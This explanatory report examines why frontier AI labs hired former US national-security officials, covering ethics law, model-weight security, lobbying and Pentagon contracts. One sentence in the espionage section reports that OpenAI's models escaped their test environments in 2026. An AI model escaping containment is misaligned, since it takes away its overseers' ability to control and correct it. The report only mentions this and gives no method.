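# Why frontier AI labs hired national-security officials, 2023–2025, and the criticism

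## Who was hired, and what the law allows former officials to do

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. During 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic recruited several former senior US national-security officials from the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025), the intelligence agencies, and the National Security Council (NSC), the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. The recruits worked on security, policy, government sales and building data centres. Critics speak of a revolving door, meaning the movement of people between government posts and the companies that those posts regulate or buy from. US law lets former officials work for such companies, but cooling-off rules lasting from one year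 to a lifetime limit their freedom to lobby the government for a new employer.

### The appointments

The well-documented run of hires began in February 2024, when Katrina Mulligan joined OpenAI. In *How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex*, an article for the investigative outlet The Lever, Henry Burke (2026) traces the strategy to January 2024, when OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy.

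In 2023 the best-known recruits were still in office. Paul Nakasone ran the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US eavesdropping agency, until early February 2024, according to heise online's *Former head of NSA and ex-general joins the OpenAI Board of Directors*. Sasha Baker was the Pentagon's acting policy chief in September 2023, the date of a photograph of her in Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026). OpenAI had an earlier link to the intelligence world through Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and Republican congressman who joined its board in 2021 and left in 2023.

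| Person | Last government post | Role at the company | Standing | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Katrina Mulligan | Chief of staff to the Secretary of the Army | OpenAI, head of national security partnerships | Employee | February 2024 |
| Paul Nakasone | Director of the NSA and commander of US Cyber Command | OpenAI, board member | Director | June 2024 |
| Sasha Baker | Deputy, and for a time acting, under secretary of defense for policy | OpenAI, head of national security policy | Employee | August 2024 |
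| Morgan Dwyer | Senior official, CHIPS Program Office, Commerce Department | OpenAI, data centres and infrastructure | Employee | August 2024 |
| Benjamin Schwartz | Head of the National Security Division, CHIPS Program Office | OpenAI, data centres and infrastructure | Employee | August 2024 |
| Joseph Larson | Deputy chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, Pentagon | OpenAI, head of government | Employee | July 2025 |
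| Tarun Chhabra | NSC coordinator for technology and national security | Anthropic, head of national security policy | Employee | 2025 |
| Richard Fontaine | Earlier service at the NSC, the State Department and on the Defense Policy Board | Anthropic, Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustee | By August 2025 |
| David Cohen | Deputy director of the CIA | Anthropic, advisory council | Outside adviser | August 2025 |
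| Dave Luber | Director of cybersecurity, NSA | Anthropic, advisory council | Outside adviser | August 2025 |
| Patrick Shanahan | Acting secretary of defense | Anthropic, advisory council | Outside adviser | August 2025 |

Some of these dates are better supported than others. The months when OpenAI's employees joined come from Burke, whose article is hostile to the company. OpenAI (2024) announced Nakasone's appointment on June 13. The month Chhabra joined is uncertain. Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, a conference biography, lists him at the NSC from 2021 to 2025. Varnham O'Regan, in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*, reported that Anthropic had hired several former Biden staffers before June, which irritated Trump officials working on AI.

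Mulligan's last government job was chief of staff to Army Secretary Christine Wormuth, according to her biographies from the Aspen Security Forum (*Katrina Mulligan*) and Sunnylands (*Katrina Mulligan*). Before that she was principal deputy assistant secretary of defense for special operations, the only one of her posts that the advocacy group Revolving Door Project mentions in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026). Burke's article suggests that her special-operations connections could help OpenAI reach the classified budget, but those connections date from the earlier job, not her last one. Perry World House's *Sasha Baker* lists both of Baker's Pentagon policy posts and her time at the NSC in 2021–22.

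Dwyer and Schwartz fit the label "national-security hire" loosely. They came from the Commerce Department office that awards subsidies for chip factories, and OpenAI hired them to help build data centres. Both had earlier worked at the Pentagon, where Schwartz advised on terrorism and South Asia policy under Obama and Dwyer was the senior aide to the civilian in charge of military research. Mulligan, Baker, Larson and Chhabra, by contrast, work on national security day to day.

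Nakasone and Fontaine are not employees. As a director, Nakasone helps oversee OpenAI but does not run any part of it day to day. Fontaine, who heads the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, is further removed from operations as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body that selects members of the company's board and advises its leadership. Trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic.

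The advisory council is looser still. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* lists eleven founding members, Fontaine among them. Besides Cohen, Luber and Shanahan they include:

- two former senators, the Republican Roy Blunt and the Democrat Jon Tester;
- two former heads of the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby;
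- Christopher Fonzone, once the top lawyer for the director of national intelligence;
- Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken, who advised the Republican House speaker and the Democratic Senate leader on national security.

Several of the advisers had other business interests. Shanahan, for example, was chief executive of the aircraft-parts maker Spirit AeroSystems and sat on the board of the defence contractor Leidos. It is not clear from the announcement whether Anthropic pays its advisers. Reuters reported that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a comparable council.

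OpenAI has also hired from both parties. Burke reports that the company hired two former aides to the Republican senator Lindsey Graham, Matt Rimkunas in April 2024 and Meghan Dorn that autumn, and that both are now registered lobbyists for OpenAI. It later hired Connie LaRossa, who had worked on legislative affairs at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security and then on Google's national security team.

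Meta's recruits had more of a background in diplomacy. The Revolving Door Project found nine former Biden officials there, all from the State Department or the White House. The one most similar to the OpenAI and Anthropic hires is Alicia Romano, who advised the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology and now manages public policy at Meta. The group published no totals for Google or xAI, but neither company can have had more than nine people on the group's list, since Meta ranked third among all employers.

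### How many in all

The Revolving Door Project's figures are the most cited measure of the trend. As of August 12, 2026, it counted 22 former Biden officials at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic and nine at Meta. The group says it aims to persuade a future Democratic administration not to give these people senior posts again.

Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists people who served in the executive branch under Biden and now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. It defines "AI company" broadly, to include chipmakers, lobbying groups, consultancies and venture capital firms. Researchers judged seniority by title and scope of work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. The full list had 98 people on August 3 and more than 100 on August 12.

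The count is both too broad and too narrow to measure national-security hiring. It covers every kind of post, so OpenAI's 22 include people from the Treasury and the Justice Department, and one of Meta's nine manages a child-safety project. It also covers only one administration, which leaves out Graham's former aides as well as Shanahan and Gordon-Hagerty, who served in the first Trump administration. Burke's tally for OpenAI, "over a dozen" people of both parties with national-security experience, is less precise but more relevant.

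The tracker doesn't show what share of Biden's officials went into AI, because it lists only those who did. Pirate Wires instead started with 35 former Biden staffers who had worked on AI policy and looked up where they went. Most of the leading ones had gone to universities and think tanks, with some in industry. The smaller numbers in the August newsletter call for some caution, because its heading gives three hires for the data-analysis contractor Palantir and the text below gives two.

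### The cooling-off rules

The main statute, section 207 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, restricts former officers, employees, and elected officials. The government's ethics office explains in an overview titled *18 U.S.C. § 207* that none of the seven restrictions bars a person from working for any employer, public or private. The statute makes it a crime, in circumstances it defines, for a former official to communicate with or appear before the government on someone else's behalf with the intent to influence it.

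The law permanently bars a former official from representing a company before any federal agency or court on a particular matter, such as a contract, if the official worked on it "personally and substantially" and it involved specific parties at the time. If the matter was only under the official's responsibility during the last year of service, the ban lasts two years. Senior officials, including every general and admiral, also may not contact their former department or agency for one year to seek official action on any matter, even one they never dealt with in office. For cabinet secretaries and the most senior White House staff, this restriction lasts two years and also covers contact with top appointees across the executive branch.

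Congress added a second set of restrictions, for the Pentagon alone, in section 1045 of the defence authorisation act for 2018. The main provision, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Miscellaneous Prohibitions and Penalties*, bans officials from "lobbying activities with respect to the Department of Defense" after they leave. The Department of Defense's *Prohibition of Lobbying Activity by Former DoD Senior Officials* (2020) covers how the Pentagon applies the ban. It lasts two years for three- and four-star officers and their civilian equivalents, and one year for one- and two-star officers and their equivalents.

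During that time they may not lobby the Pentagon's generals, admirals or political appointees. They also may not lobby senior officials elsewhere in the executive branch on matters to which the Pentagon is a party. This second ban also covers work behind the scenes, so research for a colleague's meeting with those officials can break it, though the same research for a meeting inside the Pentagon does not.

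Section 1045 has broad exceptions and carries no penalty. A former official may ask for a meeting, answer a senior official's question in writing, respond to a published call for bids, or say whatever an existing contract requires, although section 207 may still forbid some of this.

The rules restricted some people in the table more than others. Chhabra left from the NSC, so section 1045 did not apply to that job. Shanahan's time-limited restrictions had expired years before he joined Anthropic's council. Presidents can also add limits by having appointees sign an ethics pledge. Biden's pledge extended the one-year bar to two years, but it did not cover serving military officers.

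### A general who retires in February and joins in June

Nakasone, a four-star general, retired in February 2024, according to Cooper (2024), and joined an AI company's board that June. The restriction period under section 1045 starts when an officer formally retires, not when the officer hands over command and goes on leave, so a general who did not formally retire until the summer would face a later end date.

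| What the general does for the company | June 2024 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sits on the board and advises on security | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Helps colleagues prepare a pitch to the Pentagon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Helps colleagues prepare a pitch to White House staff about a Pentagon contract | No | No | Yes |
| Asks a serving general at the old agency for a new contract | No | No | Yes |
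| Asks a colonel or career civil servant there for the same contract | No | Yes | Yes |
| Argues the company's case on a contract the general worked on in office | No | No | No |

In June 2024, General Nakasone could lawfully advise OpenAI on protecting its model weights, because that work happens inside the company. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model. His first assignment, a seat on the board's Safety and Security Committee, was this kind of work. He could also explain to the sales team how the Pentagon buys software and who makes the decisions, and he could help write the pitch, provided that a colleague delivered it. He could also approach members of Congress, who vote on the defence budget, since these restrictions concern contact with the executive branch and the courts.

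By March 2025 the one-year bar has expired, so the general may now lobby the colonel who runs a programme, but still not the assistant secretary who oversees it.

The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that does research for the Pentagon, found section 1045 the most problematic of the provisions it reviewed. IDA argued that the ban on behind-the-scenes help has little to do with preventing improper influence, and that the limits on contact outside the Pentagon cover many organisations where a former defence official is unlikely to know anyone. This criticism seems right, because the rule can forbid a harmless briefing note for a meeting at another department while allowing the help that a company selling to the Pentagon would most want. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog, was more worried about enforcement. The Pentagon keeps a database of officials who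 leave for contractors, and during the first Trump administration POGO complained that neither Congress nor the department would make it public, which left outsiders with no good way to spot violations.

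## Protecting the models and influencing policy

The cooling-off rules allow former officials to help a lab protect its models and decide what to ask the federal government for. A lab could want both kinds of help even if it never sold anything to the government.

### What spies could take

A thief who copies a frontier model's weights can use the model without the enormous computing power needed to train it. The thief can run the copy on other machines, where the lab cannot monitor it, enforce its usage policy or recall the copy, and can retrain it to answer requests that the original refuses.

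Unpublished research is also worth stealing. In December 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026).

Employees as well as hackers can steal a company's secrets. In March 2024 prosecutors charged Linwei Ding with four counts of stealing AI trade secrets from Google, where he had worked. He was secretly working for two Chinese technology companies at the time of the alleged thefts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*.

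Intelligence agencies have dealt with hacking and insider threats for decades. Someone who has worked at one knows how state hackers choose targets and how foreign services recruit employees. They can also set up staff vetting, which checks applicants' identities and foreign ties, and insider-risk monitoring, which looks for warning signs such as an engineer opening files unrelated to the job. Few young software companies have much experience with vetting or monitoring of this kind.

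### Nakasone joins the board

OpenAI gave security as its reason for appointing Paul Nakasone in June 2024, saying it needed to protect the supercomputers that train its models, the models' weights, and its customers' data. It also expected him to help it learn how AI could detect attacks on hospitals, schools and banks. The announcement did not mention military customers.

The Safety and Security Committee was 16 days old when Paul Nakasone joined it. OpenAI had given the committee 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Four directors led it, including Sam Altman, who as chief executive was reviewing his own company's work. Five senior employees also sat on it, including the head of security. OpenAI also planned to consult two former government cybersecurity officials, Rob Joyce and John Carlin, and Joyce was already advising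 the company. OpenAI could therefore get this kind of advice without giving anyone a board seat.

The committee replaced a safety team that OpenAI had disbanded after several of its leaders quit, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024). That team, called Superalignment, had studied how people could control AI systems more capable than themselves. Nakasone specialized in keeping intruders out of computer networks, so his arrival did little to replace the expertise OpenAI had lost.

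Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013, responded the next day by telling people never to trust OpenAI or its products. He called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision to put a former NSA director*). Snowden said there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board. He didn't name it, but he presumably meant surveillance, since people tell ChatGPT a great deal about themselves. A year earlier, he had also attacked OpenAI for keeping its training data and weights from the public, so he disagreed with the company that the weights needed guarding.

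Stavroula Pabst, writing in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of US military spending, was more concerned with money and war. She agreed that AI safety was of the utmost importance, but said OpenAI should not use it to "ram through" an appointment that would help normalize military AI. She saw the committee as an attempt to win back a reputation for safety after the departures, and Nakasone's seat as another example of the revolving door. She noted that US military and intelligence contracts with major tech firms between 2019 and 2022 had a combined ceiling of at least $53 billion. OpenAI's usage policy still banned communications surveillance, but she doubted the ban would mean much with a former NSA director on the board.

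Pabst's argument about safety is well supported, because OpenAI responded to the loss of safety researchers with a committee of directors and managers, and then added a cybersecurity expert. Her argument about militarisation is weaker. OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses in January 2024, while Nakasone was still running the NSA, so his appointment cannot have caused that change. It may have confirmed a direction the company had already chosen.

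### What a director can see and order

Directors see what managers report to the board, can ask for more, and vote on major decisions as a group. A single director ordinarily has no authority to tell an engineer to hand over users' conversations. OpenAI's committee could at first only make recommendations. In September 2024, Altman left the committee, Nakasone stayed, and it gained the power to delay the release of a model. That power doesn't give directors access to user data, though security briefings may still teach them a lot about how the company stores data and answers government requests.

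It is also unclear why the NSA would need a sympathetic director on the board, since the government can already use court orders and surveillance law to compel US companies to hand over data. Such a director would matter more where the company has a choice, such as whether to fight a demand in court or volunteer information. Outsiders would rarely learn of these decisions, which makes Snowden's charge hard to disprove.

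Snowden claimed to know OpenAI's motive for appointing Nakasone, but his claim is hard to credit because the evidence he gave was Nakasone's old job at the NSA. The agency's record is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't establish OpenAI's motive. Neither Roytburg nor Pabst reported any act of surveillance connected with the appointment.

### Espionage against the labs

The security case for hiring from the intelligence agencies looked stronger by late 2026. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarised a Financial Times investigation, published that November, into state espionage against technology companies. OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic had recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. In a filing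 before its stock-market listing, Anthropic warned that people had applied for jobs under false identities and that foreign governments might pressure employees after they joined.

Most of these recruits do security work every day. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Board directors don't screen job applicants or search offices, so the Financial Times reporting supports hiring intelligence officers as staff more than it supports giving a former NSA chief a board seat. The reporting also came more than two years after Nakasone's appointment, so it is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives in 2024, although the Google case shows that the danger was already publicly known.

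One incident shows the value and limits of such staff. On September 30, 2026, an OpenAI team that searches rooms for bugs found a recording device behind a television in an executive conference room, according to Forlini (2026), in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*. Few companies have such a team. The FBI later arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national. But the room had no security camera when someone planted the device, and the FBI alleges that the engineer got back in on October 5, five days after the discovery.

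The FBI's arrest of an OpenAI engineer is weaker evidence of state spying than the headlines suggested. Tucker (2026) reported in *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* that prosecutors charged him with using a device to intercept conversations but did not explain in their complaint why he wanted the recordings. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

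OpenAI employees had been complaining about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could read about many projects unrelated to their own work. Some employees who took their worries to executives and the board concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

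OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and does not store model weights in the shared repository. In August 2026 it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that executives also ignored two employees who raised security concerns months before OpenAI's models escaped from their test environments in 2026. The executives told them that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. Nakasone had been on the board for well over a year by then.

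Anthropic has similar weaknesses. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reported that security reviews put both companies at or below level 3 on the research institute RAND's five-level scale for how well a lab protects its model weights. A lab at level 3 can keep out criminals but not skilled hackers working for a government. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Faisal notes that Anthropic, in its own risk report that August, treated sophisticated insiders and the most advanced state attacks as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. Anthropic added that no frontier developer does better.

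Brianna Rosen, a former NSC official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times that it would help to cut systems off from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. These measures could slow model development. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the labs to do more.

The labs seem to have had enough people who could warn them of the danger, but they were unwilling to accept delays. A former general on the board can argue for delays but cannot impose them alone.

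### From government policy to company policy

Officials who move to a lab know which arguments persuaded the government to adopt a rule, which agencies resisted, and who is likely to decide the next one. This knowledge helps the company choose its position and write its proposals.

Tarun Chhabra is the clearest example. At the NSC he led the development of US policy on export controls, according to his Aspen Security Forum biography, and handled related diplomacy with allies including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The most important controls for AI restrict sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Anthropic argues for such controls, and Chhabra can tell the company where a draft rule is likely to have loopholes, or which allied government would need to cooperate.

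The controls also suit Anthropic's business. The company buys chips rather than selling them to China, and the controls hold back its Chinese competitors. But Chhabra worked for this policy in government, before he had a job at an AI company to protect, so it looks as though Anthropic hired someone who already agreed with it. Still, a senator may take his advice as the judgment of a former official when it is also the position of a company that stands to gain.

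Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz brought OpenAI knowledge of how the government judges projects costing billions of dollars and what security conditions it may attach. Both had worked in the Commerce Department office that subsidised chip manufacturers. Dwyer had directed the assembly of a $39 billion portfolio of chip-factory investments there and sat on the programme's investment committee, according to the Revolving Door Project. The office did not subsidise AI labs, so neither of them went to work for a company they had been funding.

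This is useful for building data centres and for changing the rules on building them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both pushed for faster federal permits for them.

### Lobbying and the next administration

OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to the Revolving Door Project. The group also reports that OpenAI paid outside lobbying firms $660,000 and Anthropic paid them $1.54 million. The first figures may already include these payments, because companies normally count outside firms in their own totals. The sums cover every subject the companies lobby on, including OpenAI's campaign for federal law to override state AI laws, so they do not measure spending on national security policy alone.

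AI companies' interest in defence policy has grown. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* reports that nine firms with recent Pentagon AI awards, or large stakes in companies that won them, increased their spending on defence lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million over a decade. The largest weapons makers still spend far more.

The Revolving Door Project sees hiring as another way of buying influence, aimed at a future Democratic administration. Former Biden officials are natural candidates for its senior jobs, and they could return to office with friends in the industry and sympathy for its views. The group worries most about posts in AI policy and procurement.

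This would explain why the labs value people with little influence over the Trump administration, some of whose officials resented Anthropic's hiring of former Biden officials. Anthropic pays Ballard Partners, a lobbying firm with links to Trump, for access to the current government. People who moved from industry into government have had more direct influence. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI chief, softened an order asking labs to let the government review new models for 30 days before release, and that Trump signed the revised version.

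There are more innocent explanations for the hires. Chhabra's record suggests that shared conviction can be enough to explain a hire. Labs that deal with export rules, building permits and foreign spies also need people who understand government, whichever party is in power. And many Biden officials lost their posts in January 2025 and needed new jobs.

That last explanation fits Chhabra but not most of OpenAI's best-known recruits. Katrina Mulligan, Sasha Baker, Dwyer and Schwartz had all joined the company by August 2024, before anyone knew whether the Democrats would lose the election. Their hiring dates do not show whether OpenAI wanted influence with the next administration or simply needed help with data centres and Washington, because the timing would suit either aim.

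The Revolving Door Project identifies no government decision that any of these officials has changed for a lab. It mainly warns about what they might do if they return to office. A president could reduce that risk by barring them from decisions that affect their former employers. But a rule on export controls or data-centre permits affects every frontier lab, and an official barred from all such decisions would be of little use in an AI post.

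## Winning defence and intelligence work

Sales to the government are easier to document than influence over policy, because the companies and the Pentagon usually announce their agreements. OpenAI had to change its rules before it could seek many of these agreements.

### OpenAI drops its military ban

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. OpenAI then rewrote the page without announcing the change, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. The new policy prohibited using the service to "harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but omitted "military and warfare".

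OpenAI gave two explanations for removing the words "military and warfare" from its policy. Its spokesperson Niko Felix first said the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. He would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. He later added by email that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and that the new policy allowed it to discuss such projects. The second explanation is more convincing, since the old wording was already easy to understand.

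Three outside experts thought the change loosened the policy. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits, said the old policy clearly ruled out military work, while the new one emphasised flexibility and compliance with the law. She thought the new wording offered less protection because developing weapons and fighting wars are often lawful.

Lucy Suchman, an emerita professor at Lancaster University who has studied AI since the 1970s, thought the shift from "military and warfare" to "weapons" allowed OpenAI to support military operations as long as it did not help develop a weapon in the narrow sense. She called that distinction "disingenuous", because a weapon depends on the command and control systems around it.

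Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, was struck by the timing, given the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza. She called the new language vague and asked how OpenAI would enforce it. The same question applied to the old policy. The year before, OpenAI had declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce its ban, and some US military personnel already seemed to be using ChatGPT for paperwork. The ban probably did more to prevent official contracts than everyday use.

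### Selling through other companies

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic both approached military customers through companies that already supplied the military. A firm that handles secret data for the Pentagon needs approved computer systems and people who understand government purchasing, and both take time to acquire.

OpenAI had an early route into defence work through Microsoft, a major defence contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its software. Lazzaro (2024) reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that Microsoft and Palantir agreed in August 2024 to offer AI services, including OpenAI's GPT-4, to defence and intelligence agencies on classified systems. OpenAI also signed with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy technology quickly. The Pentagon had 83 active contracts for generative AI at the time, none of them in OpenAI's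 name, but Lazzaro noted that OpenAI's work could be hidden in other companies' contracts.

Anthropic kept its general restrictions but made exceptions for particular customers. In June 2024, *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced that selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, including identifying covert influence campaigns and giving early warning of military activity. Its bans on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious hacking still applied.

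Unlike OpenAI's new rules, Anthropic's contracts with individual agencies are not public. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as in force in late 2026, forbids targeting, fire control and battlefield management for ordinary customers. For government customers, it allows the company to tailor restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers if the company judges the safeguards adequate. The clause allowing this does not list any restrictions that must stay in place.

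On November 7, 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced an agreement with Amazon Web Services (AWS) to give defence and intelligence agencies access to Claude. Agencies would use the models inside Palantir's data-analysis software to process large amounts of information, find patterns and review documents. Palantir ran the software on a system with Impact Level 6 accreditation, which the Pentagon requires for data classified up to secret. Palantir and AWS were among a limited number of companies with that accreditation.

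Companies that already understood government contracting had a head start, as Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) pointed out. Meta also worked with 14 partners that month for its Llama models, including Lockheed Martin and Booz Allen, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*.

OpenAI then moved closer to combat work on December 4, 2024, when it agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. Anduril and OpenAI's *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024) describes a plan to train models on Anduril's data about drone threats to help operators "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". Burke dates the partnership to June 2025, but Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) confirms the earlier date.

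The companies stressed that the system would protect US and allied troops. But OpenAI would supply part of a system for responding to attacks while its policy still banned weapons development, which was close to what Suchman had predicted eleven months earlier.

### Government products and Pentagon awards

By June 2025 both labs were selling products made for government. On June 6 Anthropic announced its Claude Gov models, which agencies were already using on classified systems (*Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, 2025). Anthropic had built them using feedback from those agencies. The models refused fewer requests involving classified material and were better at languages important to national security.

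On June 16 OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Government, which brought its existing work for NASA, the Treasury, the Air Force Research Laboratory and others under one name. Its first new partner was the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), under a contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's examples of the work included health care for service members, data on purchasing, and cyber defence. The Pentagon described the work more broadly, as covering "both warfighting and enterprise domains". An OpenAI official said the company's ban on developing or using weapons would apply, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025).

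Four weeks later, on July 14, CDAO (2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google and xAI, and listed OpenAI's award with the same ceiling. It wanted the four companies to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out a series of tasks with limited supervision. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) reported that xAI used the occasion to launch its government business.

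The Pentagon could spend up to $800 million across the four awards. When it made OpenAI's award, it committed $1,999,998, about 1 percent of that award's ceiling. Breaking Defense thought the deal looked firmer than many large Pentagon technology contracts because OpenAI was due to finish by July 2026. Those contracts can run for a decade and guarantee only a small share of the headline sum.

That proved too optimistic. At the end of March 2026, HigherGov, a website that compiles federal contract records, still showed only about $2 million committed to the contract. The Pentagon had also extended the work to June 2027.

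Other agreements may bring in more money. According to HigherGov, US Cyber Command signed a one-year deal with OpenAI in October 2025 for training on an AI platform and committed the full $3.5 million. That was more than had been committed under the better-known agreement.

OpenAI and Anthropic both received "other transaction agreements" for prototypes. These are exempt from most rules for ordinary federal contracts, which makes them faster to sign and easier for companies new to defence work. CDAO made the awards under its own authority and presented this as proof that the Pentagon could buy new technology as fast as it develops. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often give the same company a production contract without a new competition, so even a small first agreement may be worth winning.

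### Did the hires win the contracts?

Burke makes the fullest case that the hires led to contracts. According to the line under his headline in The Lever, OpenAI recruited insiders and "turned their connections into Pentagon contracts", but in the article he writes only that the hires "appeared to pay off".

The table compares each move with the recruits from the earlier roster who had already joined.

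| Date | Move | Recruits already in place |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its military ban | None |
| June 2024 | Anthropic makes exceptions for government users | None |
| November 2024 | Anthropic's agreement with Palantir and AWS | None |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's partnership with Anduril | Mulligan, Nakasone, Baker, Dwyer, Schwartz |
| Early June 2025 | Anthropic announces Claude Gov | Possibly Chhabra and Fontaine |
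| Mid-June 2025 | CDAO award to OpenAI | Mulligan, Nakasone, Baker, Dwyer, Schwartz |
| July 2025 | CDAO award to Anthropic | Possibly Chhabra and Fontaine |

Katrina Mulligan's role at OpenAI is the best evidence for Burke's claim. She joined OpenAI a month after the policy change to structure agreements with the Pentagon and other national security customers. Two weeks before the CDAO award, she described four projects to The Washington Times (2025), including one she said she was working on with the Pentagon. When OpenAI won the award, she spoke for the company. She very likely worked on the deal.

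But this shows only that she helped with the sale. Any company selling to the Pentagon needs someone to negotiate, and a former official is a natural choice. Burke would also need to show that OpenAI would have lost the award, or received worse terms, without her.

Joseph Larson had been a deputy at the office that made the award, which seems an even more direct link, but he joined OpenAI in July 2025, a month after it won. Burke's argument is stronger for the agreement of early 2026, when the Pentagon reportedly contacted Larson as its relations with Anthropic broke down. Baker and Mulligan both spoke at a company meeting, where one of them discussed that breakdown, according to Fortune (2026). The former officials were clearly part of OpenAI's government business by then, but that does not explain the June 2025 award.

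The other awards also count against the claim. Google and xAI did not have OpenAI's recruits, but their awards had the same ceiling. When CDAO announced OpenAI's award, an official told Breaking Defense that partnerships with other frontier labs would follow within weeks. The office seems to have planned to try several leading labs at once, which would have made any one company's connections less important.

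Google and xAI are imperfect comparisons, though, because they had their own connections. Google had a national security team, and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had worked in the Trump administration until that May. Their awards show that a lab could succeed without OpenAI's recruits, but not that connections made no difference.

Meta also hired from the Biden administration but was not among the four winners, though it is unclear whether it applied. The record of OpenAI's award describes it as competitive but does not give the number of bidders, so outsiders cannot compare the winners with those that lost.

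Anthropic is the strongest counterexample. Its models reached classified systems through Palantir in 2024, before any of the recruits in the table had joined. When Anthropic won its CDAO award, its head of public sector said its first national security deployments had begun more than a year earlier. At that stage, having a partner with the right accreditation seems to have mattered more than employing a former official.

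The Cyber Command agreement is closer to what critics of the revolving door fear, because Paul Nakasone ran the command until early 2024 and was on OpenAI's board when the company signed. His dual connection deserves scrutiny, but it is not evidence that he had any part in the sale. HigherGov lists the award as open to full competition, and Burke does not mention it.

OpenAI's decision to sell to the military most likely led to both the hires and the contracts. The company changed its policy first, then recruited people who knew how the Pentagon worked. These recruits helped it pursue business it already wanted, and may have made agreements quicker or larger. Determining whether they did would require evidence beyond the order of events, such as emails, meeting records and the losing bids.

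Burke also suggests that OpenAI turned to defence to cover its losses, and the magazine Jacobin republished his article as *OpenAI Is Bleeding Cash. Its Solution?*. The 2025 award could not have helped much. The full $200 million was 2 percent of the $10 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI then reported, and the $2 million committed was 0.02 percent. OpenAI may have hoped for much larger contracts later.

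### Technology executives in uniform

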